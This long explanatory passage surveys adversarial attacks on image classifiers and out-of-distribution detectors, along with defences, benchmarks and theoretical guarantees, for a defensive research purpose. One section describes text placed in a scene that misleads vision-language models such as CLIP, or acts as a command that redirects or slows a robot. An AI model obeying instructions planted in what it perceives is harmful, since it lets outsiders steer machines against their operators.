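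An attacker alters a photograph of a pedestrian until the classifier labels it "car". If the altered image differs from the average car by 2 in both features, its distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17, and the detector rejects it. If it differs by 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, its distance is 1 + 1 = 2, and the detector accepts it. Lowering the threshold to 2 would not help much, because the detector would then reject about 37% of real cars. The altered pedestrian has the same two feature values as an ordinary car, so no rule based on those features can separate them, and the engineers would need different features.

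The attacker has some control over which of these happens. An attacker who only wants the label "car" may stop at the first altered image that gets it, even if its features are odd. But one who knows about the detector can keep searching for an image that gets the label and also has a small distance. Tests against attackers who ignore the detector can therefore make it look much better than it is.

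Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag an altered photograph of a car. Grosse and colleagues wanted to flag it. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, consider that a mistake, because the object is still a car and rejecting it is a false alarm. They want a detector to accept familiar objects and reject outliers, whether or not the image has been altered.

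Rejecting the altered car discards a useful answer if adversarial training has made the classifier label it correctly, but rejection is the better policy if the classifier labels the car a traffic light. A detector that measures only whether the object belongs to a known class cannot distinguish these cases, so it can accept a wrong label even when its own measurement is correct.

### What adaptive attacks did to detectors

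Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), including the two methods of Grosse and colleagues, and defeated all ten with attacks that took the detectors into account. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reported attack success rates close to 100% against two other detectors of adversarial inputs, feature squeezing and MagNet.

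One possible response is to combine several signals, so that an attack that leaves one normal disturbs another. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three: a measure of how easily the network's decision would flip, a check on whether the prediction changes when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped, and energy. They compared the combination with 15 other detectors on four networks trained on ImageNet, using ten attacks aimed only at the classifier.

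TriScore had the highest average AUROC for detecting altered images on all four networks, but its averages were only 62.1% to 72.0%, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary outliers, seven other detectors did better. The best of those, CADRef, compares learned features. CADRef and two other feature-based methods each lost 26 to 28 percentage points when the test changed from outliers to altered images. In this comparison, no detector was the best at both tasks, even though none of the attacks was designed to evade them.

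Gursoy and Mansard then tested TriScore against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. They used 2,000 images for each network, limited the attacker's changes to 4/255 in the maximum norm, and set the detector's threshold to reject 5% of unaltered images. The table gives the share of altered images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted.

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on both |
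|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

With Swin-T, the system stopped about five in six attacks of the ordinary kind but fewer than one in a hundred of the adaptive kind, so an engineer who tested it only with the ordinary attack would greatly overestimate its protection. The 16.3% figure for the ordinary attack may also be too favourable. In another of the paper's tests, which pooled all ten ordinary attacks, TriScore flagged only 6.8% of the altered images for Swin-T at the same false alarm rate. Differences between the attacks may explain part of this gap. This uncertainty does not affect the right-hand column, because it records attacks that succeeded.

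The adaptive attacker has to balance fooling the classifier against looking normal to the detector. When the attack put by far the most weight on looking normal, only 15% to 24% of the images did both. A team that had tested only that weighting would have reported a strong defence. An adaptive test therefore needs a serious search for the best attack, as the MeanSparse episode also showed for classifiers.

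The same altered images also evaded five other detectors, including confidence and energy, at least 99% of the time, although the images weren't designed to evade them. This suggests that running several such detectors together would add little protection. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it, and they claim an advantage only against attacks that don't target it.

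### Altering an outlier

All of these attacks started from photographs of known classes. An attacker can also start from an image outside those classes, such as a kangaroo, a company logo or random noise. An unaltered outlier is of little use to an attacker, who cannot choose the label it will get. The classifier also tends to be less confident about it, so a detector has a fair chance of rejecting it. In a CIFAR-10 example from Sehwag and colleagues, unaltered outliers received ten assorted labels at an average confidence of 53%. Once they had been altered, the classifier labelled them all "cat" with 100% confidence.

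This attacker faces little trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading a detector based on confidence or energy, because raising the wrong class's score helps with both. The kangaroo in the earlier example had a score of 6 for "car" and an energy of −6.01, so a detector with a threshold of −8 rejected it. If an attacker alters the image so that the car score rises to 8.1 and the other scores stay the same, the energy falls to −8.10 and the detector accepts it. Confidence in "car" also rises, from 98.9% to 99.9%.

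Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors that caught close to 85% of unaltered outliers but missed up to 99.8% of those altered by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 81.6% of the time against ODIN, which adjusts softmax confidence to separate outliers better, and 47.1% of the time against a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on artificial outliers.

Attackers can also use outliers to get around defences that work well for familiar images. Sehwag and colleagues tried to make a classifier with adversarial training output a label they had chosen. They succeeded for 22.9% of familiar CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of images that started as random noise. For a classifier with a provable defence, the corresponding rates were 15.1% and 29.1%.

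Neither result means that the defences fail to protect familiar images against small changes, which is what they were designed to do. The fourfold increase is also a worst case, because it compares familiar images with the most effective starting point. A person would notice an image of pure noise, and a car's camera would rarely record one.

Other outliers are more practical, such as the custom signs and logos that Sehwag and colleagues used to attack a traffic-sign classifier. These belong to none of the classifier's classes, and they do not need to look like altered speed limit signs, because people will take them for logos. A threat model that allows only small changes to real traffic signs would exclude this attack.

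In the same study, Sehwag and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a background class and training the network on altered outliers as well as altered familiar images. Training on as little as 0.5% of a collection of outliers made the network much more robust to altered images from that collection. Some of the protection carried over to outliers from collections they had not used in training. Like the background classes described earlier, this method depends on someone collecting useful examples.

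### Pushing scores in both directions

An attacker can make outliers look familiar or make familiar objects look like outliers. The first gets a kangaroo accepted as a car. The second gets a real car rejected, which may be enough for someone who wants the vehicle to stop. In 2022, Mohammad Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks on both kinds of input greatly reduced the accuracy of existing detectors. Their paper's title was *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*

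The earlier AUROC example shows how far performance can fall. The familiar images had energies of −12, −10, −7 and −5, the outliers had energies of −6 and −3, and the AUROC was 87.5%. If an attacker can lower each outlier's energy by 5, to −11 and −8, the outlier has the higher energy in only three of the eight pairs, and the AUROC falls to 37.5%. If the attacker can lower each by 10 instead, the detector ranks every outlier as more familiar than every real car, and the AUROC is zero, far worse than guessing.

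In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked several detectors for a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the attack made outliers look familiar, AUROC fell to 3.8% for softmax confidence and 3.2% for energy.

Some detectors withstand one type of attack better than another. The detector PRO changes each input slightly to see how far its score can fall, since the scores of outliers tend to fall further. With one base score, PRO's AUROC was 56.0% when the attacker made familiar images look like outliers and 10.5% when the attacker made outliers look familiar. Testing a detector against only one of these attacks could therefore be misleading.

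### What a robust detector would imply

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that anyone who has a robust detector of altered images can, in principle, build a robust classifier from it. The two problems are therefore closer in difficulty than one would expect, given that a detector only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to label the image correctly.

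Suppose that a classifier and its detector together handle a photograph robustly up to a distance ε. They accept the original and label it correctly. They also either reject or correctly label every version that an attacker can make by changing it by at most ε. A new classifier that never rejects anything can then work as follows:

1. Take the input, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
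2. Search all images within ε/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts.
3. Give the label that the old classifier assigns to the accepted image.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The old system never mislabels an accepted image within that distance, so the new classifier's label is correct.

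Nobody could run this classifier on real photographs. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels and a search distance of four grey levels, step 2 may have to examine 9^10,000 images, a number with more than 9,500 digits. But the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector protected 90% of ImageNet photographs against changes of up to 8/255, then a classifier would exist that labels 90% correctly under changes of up to 4/255. The best ImageNet classifier on RobustBench reaches 62.12% under changes of up to 4/255.

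Such a detector might still exist, because the reduction does not rule out highly robust classifiers. It might also be easier to find than a robust classifier that runs at a practical speed. But a much simpler explanation for a large claimed gain is that the attacks used to test the detector were too weak. Tramèr applied the check to more than a dozen published detectors, and most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

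The reduction concerns photographs that have a correct label on the classifier's list, so it doesn't apply directly to an altered kangaroo, which should be rejected. But telling familiar objects from outliers when an attacker can alter both is also a classification problem, with the labels "accept" and "reject". There is no third label for suspicious images, so robust outlier detection has the difficulties of robust classification.

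### Attempts at robust outlier detection

Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein published certified methods for outliers in 2020 and 2022. Their approach calculates the highest confidence a network could give to any version of an outlier changed within a stated limit. One way is to track the range each number in the network could take as every pixel varies within its own range.

For example, suppose such a calculation for a kangaroo photograph bounds the car score between 0.2 and 1.0, the pedestrian score between 0.1 and 0.6, and the cyclist score between 0 and 0.5. Confidence in "car" is highest, at 56.4%, when its score is 1.0 and the others are at their lowest. The maximum for each of the other two labels is lower. A detector that rejects anything below 90% confidence will therefore reject every altered version within the limit, including those that no known attack would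 find.

This guarantee applies to one photograph. A team can check it for every outlier it has collected, but not for objects missing from the collection. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, because the calculation allows combinations of values that no real image could produce, so it may fail to certify a photograph even when no harmful change exists. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed detection figures were well below those for unaltered outliers.

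Li, Chang and Chen use adversarial training instead. Its drawback is that the error can rise steeply if the weights move even slightly, which makes training harder and the learned features less reliable. They therefore add sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low error:

sharpness = [largest error for any weights within a small distance ρ] − [error for the current weights]

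Training reduces this quantity along with the ordinary error. The detector then measures how far an input's learned features are from those of nearby training examples. Unlike the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, it does not need a large collection of outliers for training.

The two methods scored as follows in tests by Li, Chang and Chen. Each average covers unaltered images and five kinds of attack.

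| Familiar classes | Method | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 94.2% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sharpness-aware training | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sharpness-aware training | 87.3% | 87.6% |

Most of the improvement over training without altered images came from adversarial training. Removing the sharpness step raised the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 by less than five points, while removing adversarial training raised it far more. Even with both, the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 was about 50%.

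The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because the average with attacks is slightly higher than the result without them. On CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks made detection easier, which an attacker trying to defeat the detector could avoid by leaving the images alone. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, and the paper does not describe any of them as aimed at the detection score. The results are good evidence that the detector works on images altered to fool a classifier, but weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who targets the detector.

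Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio tried to strengthen existing detectors without retraining the network. Their method, ROSS, is related to randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, runs an ordinary detection score on each, and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, because the scores of outliers tend to be less stable. For scores where high means familiar, the formula is:

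ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t)·(1 + λ/v)

Here m is the median score, v is the typical deviation from the median, t is a threshold set so that about 95% of familiar images have a median above it, and λ is a constant, usually 0.05. Suppose t is 0.90 and two images both have a median of 0.97. If the first has a v of 0.01, its final score is 0.90 + 0.07 × 6 = 1.32. If the second has a v of 0.05, its final score is 0.90 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.04. An image with a median below 0.90 gets no bonus, however stable its scores are, because some outliers have consistently low scores.

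Under the strongest attack that made CIFAR-10 outliers look familiar, ROSS raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 3.8% to 52.7%. The best version of ROSS, built on a different score, reached 58.8%. A coin toss would get 50% under any attack, so both results are only a little better than chance. On CIFAR-100, every version stayed below 50% with the same attack budget. ROSS is more useful against weaker attacks. With a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best version reached 81.0%, compared with 57.8% for softmax confidence alone.

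The amount of noise determines how much ordinary performance the method gives up. These AUROC figures are for CIFAR-10, with an attacker who makes outliers look familiar:

| Noise σ | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

An attack changes little at the highest noise level, but mainly because the detector can barely tell outliers from familiar images even without an attack. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 as a compromise. The lowest noise level would catch more outliers for a car that meets many of them by chance and almost no attackers.

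The main experiments also attacked the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues argue that this is the stronger test, because random noise makes it harder to work out which way to change an image. Their one direct attack on ROSS, using five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, was slightly weaker, but this is a small test for a method whose main claim is robustness.

### One failure in a hundred

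Detection rates mean different things for chance outliers and for attackers, even if the detector treats both the same way. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the variants of some object, such as different poses, patterns or angles. If 1,000 such objects turn up on the road by chance, the detector will miss about ten.

An attacker can test variants in advance and use only one that works. If the variants succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n gets through is:

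1 − 0.99^n

| Variants tested | Chance of finding one that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 459 | 99.0% |

A better detector helps much less against this attacker than against objects that appear by chance. If the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, only about one of the 1,000 chance objects gets through instead of ten. The attacker can still reach a 95% chance of success by testing about 3,000 variants instead of 300. Stoica and colleagues found that ROSS takes about 11 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so testing 300 images takes about three and a half seconds, and testing 3,000 takes a little over half a minute.

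This attacker needs a copy of the system, or unlimited chances to query it. An attacker who has to print each variant and put it beside a road will test far fewer variants. If the operator limits an attacker to ten attempts, the chance of success falls to 9.6%. The limit is less useful when the attacker can test variants on a substitute.

The variants may not be independent either. Three hundred slightly different versions of the same sticker might all fail for the same reason. If they amount to only 30 independent attempts, the chance of success is about 26%. But most attackers with access to the network have no reason to test variants at random. The attack on TriScore made a single guided search of 40 steps for each image, and on every network it succeeded for more than 85% of the images.

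## Inputs and attacks that nobody anticipated

The tests described so far use outliers that somebody collected and attacks that somebody programmed. A good score is evidence about how a classifier handles those inputs and others like them, but not about how it handles kinds of input that its designers didn't anticipate. Engineers can't add such inputs to the test set, because any input they can describe is one they have already anticipated.

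Random sampling from real use doesn't require anyone to imagine the errors in advance, but it finds rare ones slowly. Attenberg and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier mislabels 5% of hate-speech pages and 5% of harmless ones. People checking a random sample would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hate-speech page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. A form of hate speech that the designers had overlooked would be even rarer.

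Researchers have tried to deal with unanticipated inputs and attacks by testing defences on attacks kept out of training, searching for errors before deployment, and proving guarantees that hold for any test inputs.

### Attacks kept out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of six attacks that engineers are meant to use only for testing. One limits the sum of the pixel changes, one warps the image, and one alters it in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The other three partly cover the image with fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. In each case the attacker searches for the most harmful version. Random snow had little effect on a classifier, but lighter snow with flakes chosen by the attacker caused confident errors.

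The attacks differ in strength, so the benchmark compares each network with specialists trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × [sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths] / [sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same strengths]

If a network's six accuracies under the snow attack add up to 180% and the specialists' add up to 360%, its score is 50. The transfer score is the average over all six attacks. Kang and colleagues calculated it for networks trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes, with budgets in grey levels:

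| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, maximum-norm attack | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Maximum norm, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both norms, budgets 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

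Adversarial training helps against some attacks not used in training, since every adversarially trained network has at least twice the transfer score of the ordinary one. But raising the maximum-norm budget from 4 to 32 improved the score against the training attack and lowered the transfer score by more than ten points. A team that tested only against the training attack would have concluded that the larger budget made the network more robust.

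Training in the Euclidean norm worked better. Its budget of 2,400 equals changing every value in the image by about six grey levels. This training substantially improved the scores against every held-out attack except fog. Adding the maximum norm doubled the computation but barely improved the scores, and even the largest pair of budgets reached only 50.9. So the training gave about half the robustness that a specialist could achieve, and nobody could have predicted from the training attack that fog would be the exception. *Position* (2024), which argues for defences that can adapt to new attacks, notes that there is still little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will withstand.

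Some methods raise the transfer score without using attacks in training. AugMix, which trains on distorted images, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Training another network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Adversarial training raises the score more, but a car that rarely meets an attacker might benefit more from these methods because they do not lower clean accuracy.

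Another approach replaces the pixel budget with a perceptual one. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures the size of a change by how much it alters the features inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. This is meant to cover every change that people would not notice, whatever technique produced it. According to *Position*, training with this measure protects against several kinds of inconspicuous attack, including pixel changes, small shifts in position and changes in colour. The best CIFAR-10 network it cites had a robust accuracy of 71.6% across unforeseen attacks.

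Engineers can also penalize large changes in the network's output or features during training when the input changes slightly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) found that this generally improved accuracy against attacks left out of training, but for many networks it made the snow attack more successful. *Position* adds that stronger penalties lower accuracy on clean inputs.

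These benchmarks also become outdated. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks, because testing a network on attacks it was trained on doesn't show how well a defence transfers. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 and expanded the collection to 18 attacks, although the standard test uses only eight to save computation. Researchers invented all of these attacks, so they were "unforeseen" only in the sense that the tested network had not been trained on them. All six attacks in the earlier version also change how a familiar object looks, which leaves out attacks that change the content of a picture.

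### Words in the scene

A network trained only to separate cars, pedestrians and cyclists treats the writing on a lorry as a pattern of light and dark, so anyone writing a threat model for it had little reason to consider words. CLIP, however, learned to read as a by-product of training on images paired with text. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" when somebody stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on the apple.

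CLIP converts a photograph and the candidate phrases into lists of numbers so that it can compare them. If the photograph shows an apple and the written word "iPod", both affect its list, and the word can have the larger effect. The attacker needs only a pen, without gradients, access to the weights or a computed pattern.

The note exceeds any usual pixel budget because it changes some pixels by almost their full range, and it exceeds a perceptual budget because people see it at once. They still call the object an apple, so the correct label hasn't changed.

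Other vision-language models share this weakness with CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM that tested 99 vision-language models. Misleading text lowered their accuracy by 26% on average. Text that researchers added digitally had about the same effect as real handwriting, so a team can test for the problem without printing anything.

Later attacks use text in a scene for other purposes. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which such text acted as a command and changed what a robot did. The paper itself is about text that makes the robot's model reason for much longer than necessary. A delay can be as dangerous as a wrong label for a moving machine, but a test that counts only wrong labels would not detect it.

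A team that had put wrong name tags on objects in its 2021 test set would have anticipated the apple with the misleading label, but probably not the commands or the delays, because those rely on models that follow instructions and reason at length. Text in the scene was an unknown unknown for most designers before 2021. Misleading labels, commands and delays are now known unknowns, since engineers can generate examples of each, but a model with a new ability may also have a new weakness.

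### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues built Beat the Machine, a system that pays people to find a classifier's errors, and tried it on classifiers for hate speech and for adult content. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web addresses, and a separate group of trusted people judged the pages.

The early versions didn't work well. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether the classifier had misclassified a page, so they could not tell whether they were searching in the right way. When the system began showing the classifier's output immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. The researchers wanted hate speech that the classifier had missed, but this was much harder to find. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

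The final version made the two kinds of error separate tasks and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned one cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier had got wrong with near certainty. The comparison was a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, the usual way to check such a classifier:

| Classifier | Errors in the sample | Errors among pages workers submitted |
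|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The errors that workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the ordinary sample were borderline cases.

The comparison overstates the workers' efficiency because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. Pages they looked at and discarded don't count, whereas every page in the sample does. The 27% is also not the classifier's error rate, since workers were looking for pages likely to cause errors.

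People can submit only what they think of and can find. In the early versions, paid searchers went to whatever earned money most easily, so a rare and expensive kind of error may remain even after thousands of submissions. Web pages suit this method because anyone can find one in seconds, but someone looking for errors in a car's camera system would have to photograph or stage the scene.

Google ran a more open version in 2021. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) reports that Google invited researchers, developers and enthusiasts to search its Open Images collection for photographs that classifiers mislabel with high confidence, across 24 labels. Google suggested looking for rare objects and for familiar ones photographed from confusing angles. Searching an existing collection means that participants don't have to take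 photographs, but they can find only errors on images already in it.

Workers can also start from what the classifier appears to have learned. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* extracts simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident decisions, then asks workers to find examples that contradict them. If the rule for a car were "wide, dark and low on the road", a worker might think of a crouching kangaroo or an abandoned sofa. Workers would not have to list everything that can appear on a road, but the method would miss errors that the simplified rules do not capture.

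### Guided and automated search

Lakkaraju and colleagues use an algorithm to select which cases people should check. It starts with a large collection of unlabelled inputs and keeps those that the classifier gave a chosen label with high confidence. It then groups them by similarity in features and confidence.

The groups become the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines in which a player must discover which machine pays best while playing. At each step the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of:

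average reward so far + a bonus for groups it has checked less often

The algorithm draws an input from that group and asks a person for the correct label. In the image test, it scored 0.8 if the classifier had mislabeled the input and −0.2 if the classifier had been right. Every check removes an input from its group, so a group full of errors gradually runs out of them. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight. A result from when a group had 30 inputs left counts a third as much once 10 are left.

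In the image test, the researchers trained a classifier to separate cats from dogs using only black dogs and non-black cats. The classifier learned to use colour and confidently labelled white and brown dogs "cat". The algorithm soon concentrated on one group of white chihuahuas and another of brown dogs, and rarely chose the white cats. It later stopped choosing the chihuahuas because it had checked them all.

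Across four collections of texts and images, the errors were more concentrated in these groups than in random groups of the same sizes. The bandit algorithm came closest to the best possible sequence of choices on three collections and was narrowly beaten on the fourth. On the images, the full method also did better than checking the inputs that looked least like the training data, even though only that alternative had access to the training data. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar inputs and confident errors often don't coincide. But the study measures success as the gap from an ideal search, which ranks the methods without showing what share of all the errors each one found.

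The method can do better than random checking only if errors come in clusters and the available features can distinguish those clusters. The collection must also contain examples of the blind spot, such as white dogs. The researchers created most of the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data, so the errors may have been more neatly clustered than in a real system.

An image generator can supply pictures that no collection contains. An engineer could request thousands of pictures of pedestrians carrying ladders, mattresses or large dogs and run the classifier on them. The request also provides the correct label, so people would only have to check the apparent errors. Some of these will be the generator's mistakes, for example if it draws a cyclist when asked for a pedestrian. The search is also limited to pictures that the generator can draw and that a person or language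 model suggests.

A vision-language model could also replace the people who check labels, which would make the search much cheaper. But if it shares a weakness with the classifier, both will give the same wrong answer and the search will record no error. A misleading word on a pedestrian's jacket could cause such an error.

### Guarantees for any test input

All of these searches leave open what happens on inputs that nobody found. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that requires no assumption about where test inputs come from. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows everything about the classifier and replaces any number of test inputs with anything they choose.

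No classifier that must label every input can have such a guarantee, because an attacker who finds one error can fill the test set with copies of it. The classifier therefore has to be able to reject inputs. It also needs access to the unlabelled test inputs before it rejects any, because one copy of a mislabelled image may look normal, but 3,000 near-copies are suspicious.

The procedure, called Rejectron, works as follows:

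1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Collect n unlabelled test inputs, some or all of which an attacker may have replaced.
3. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs that remain.

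The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is of the same type as h. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, because h labels all of them correctly. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule would qualify in step 3, so the procedure would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, because every classifier it finds agrees with h on the whole training set. It also rejects few new inputs from the same distribution, because they resemble the training examples.

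In words, the theorem states that with high probability Rejectron accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of the test inputs, and that it would have rejected at most a share ε of the original inputs, before the attacker changed any. Both limits hold when ε is set to:

ε = √[(2d/n)·log₂(2n)] + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers of that type can assign two labels in every possible way.

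When d is 10, n is 100,000 and δ is 1%, ε is about 5.9%. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features, d is about 10,000, and reaching the same ε takes about 160 million training examples and as many test inputs. Deep networks are far more flexible than such a classifier, so for them the theorem is more useful for explaining what a guarantee requires than for calculating ε.

A test on handwritten letters shows why the unlabelled inputs matter. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. To imitate an attacker who repeats a known error, they took one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and added 3,000 copies to the test set, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, made errors on all the copies. A basic version of the new approach, which trains a second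 classifier to tell training images from test images, made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did handle unfamiliar shapes well, with an error rate of 0.81% on a test set that mixed in capital letters.

### What the guarantee costs

The theorem limits how many ordinary inputs the system rejects, but not how many test inputs it rejects overall. If 30% of the test inputs come from a source that training did not cover, the system may reject all of those, plus a share ε of the ordinary ones. If the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, it may reject everything. This is safe for a program that refers doubtful scans to doctors, but a self-driving car has to keep driving even if it rejects every object it detects.

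The guarantee also takes more data than ordinary learning. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many when test and training inputs come from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better in general. There is a further limit when even the best classifier of the chosen type makes some errors. If its error rate is 2%, for example, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 5%.

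Waiting for a batch of test inputs is hardest for a car, which must respond to a kangaroo immediately. But a manufacturer could run the procedure overnight on recordings from all its cars and find a cluster of unfamiliar animals. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where flagging an unusual group of lung scans from a new disease would be valuable even some time after the scans were taken. If later inputs follow the same distribution as the batch, the rejection rule also works for them, with at most twice the error.

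The correct labels must also follow a fixed rule, and the theorem covers only two labels. "Is this a pedestrian?" has a correct answer for a kangaroo, but "car, pedestrian or cyclist?" does not. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, notes that its own algorithms may decline to label an altered input but are not robust to the change. A system that has to recognise the pedestrian in an altered photograph, rather than reject the photograph, still needs adversarial training.

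Later work has mostly looked at computation. Step 3 requires finding the best classifier for a set of examples, which can take impractically long even for simple types of classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a less precise form of rejection, in which the system accepts or rejects the whole test set. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, without assumptions about the training data, any efficient method for whole test sets can be turned into an efficient one for single inputs, even though rejecting whole sets looks easier. Their construction keeps dividing the inputs into regions until the method accepts a region or the region contains almost only test inputs or almost only training examples. It then rejects the regions containing almost only test inputs.

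Theorists already had strong reasons to think that rejecting single inputs is computationally hard, even for linear classifiers. The result is discouraging because it means that rejecting whole test sets is hard as well. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the training data follows a simple pattern, such as a bell curve, and gives efficient methods for that case. Klivans and colleagues avoid it for linear classifiers by letting the algorithm request labels for inputs of its own choice before it receives the test set.

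*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn to act by copying demonstrations. These systems stop acting where a classifier would reject an input. According to the paper, a guarantee against arbitrary change needs either assumptions about the situation or permission to sometimes not act. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

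### Estimating what remains undiscovered

An unknown unknown becomes a known unknown once somebody finds it and describes it well enough to test. If a team finds failures by random sampling, the rate at which new kinds turn up gives some indication of how many are left.

In 1953, I. J. Good built on an idea of Alan Turing's and published the standard method for estimating the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet seen. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a fleet of cars records 50,000 objects that are not on its list of labels, and 20 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next such object is of a new kind is then about 20 in 50,000, or one in 2,500.

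This estimates how often new kinds will turn up, not how many there are or how dangerous they are. The one in 2,500 could consist of a few dozen kinds or of tens of thousands, each extremely rare. If a random sample of 10,000 objects contains nothing new, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The estimate applies only to the conditions under which the cars made the recordings, so recordings from Sweden can't be used to estimate how often new kinds would turn up in Australia.

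The rate at which a directed search finds errors is harder to interpret because it depends on the searchers. In the cat and dog experiment, the algorithm stopped finding errors among the chihuahuas because the collection had no more chihuahuas, not because the classifier had learned to recognise them. A fall in submissions to Beat the Machine could mean that few errors remain, or that the remaining ones take too long to find to be worth the 50-cent payment.

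Using two teams can help estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. If one team finds 30 kinds, another finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's kinds. If the teams worked independently, this suggests that the second team found about a third of all kinds, so the total is about 20 × 3 = 60. Together the teams have found 40, which leaves about 20. But teams with the same training tend to think of the same things. If 15 kinds had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, with only five left, but the overlap might be larger only because the teams think alike and have overlooked the same failures.

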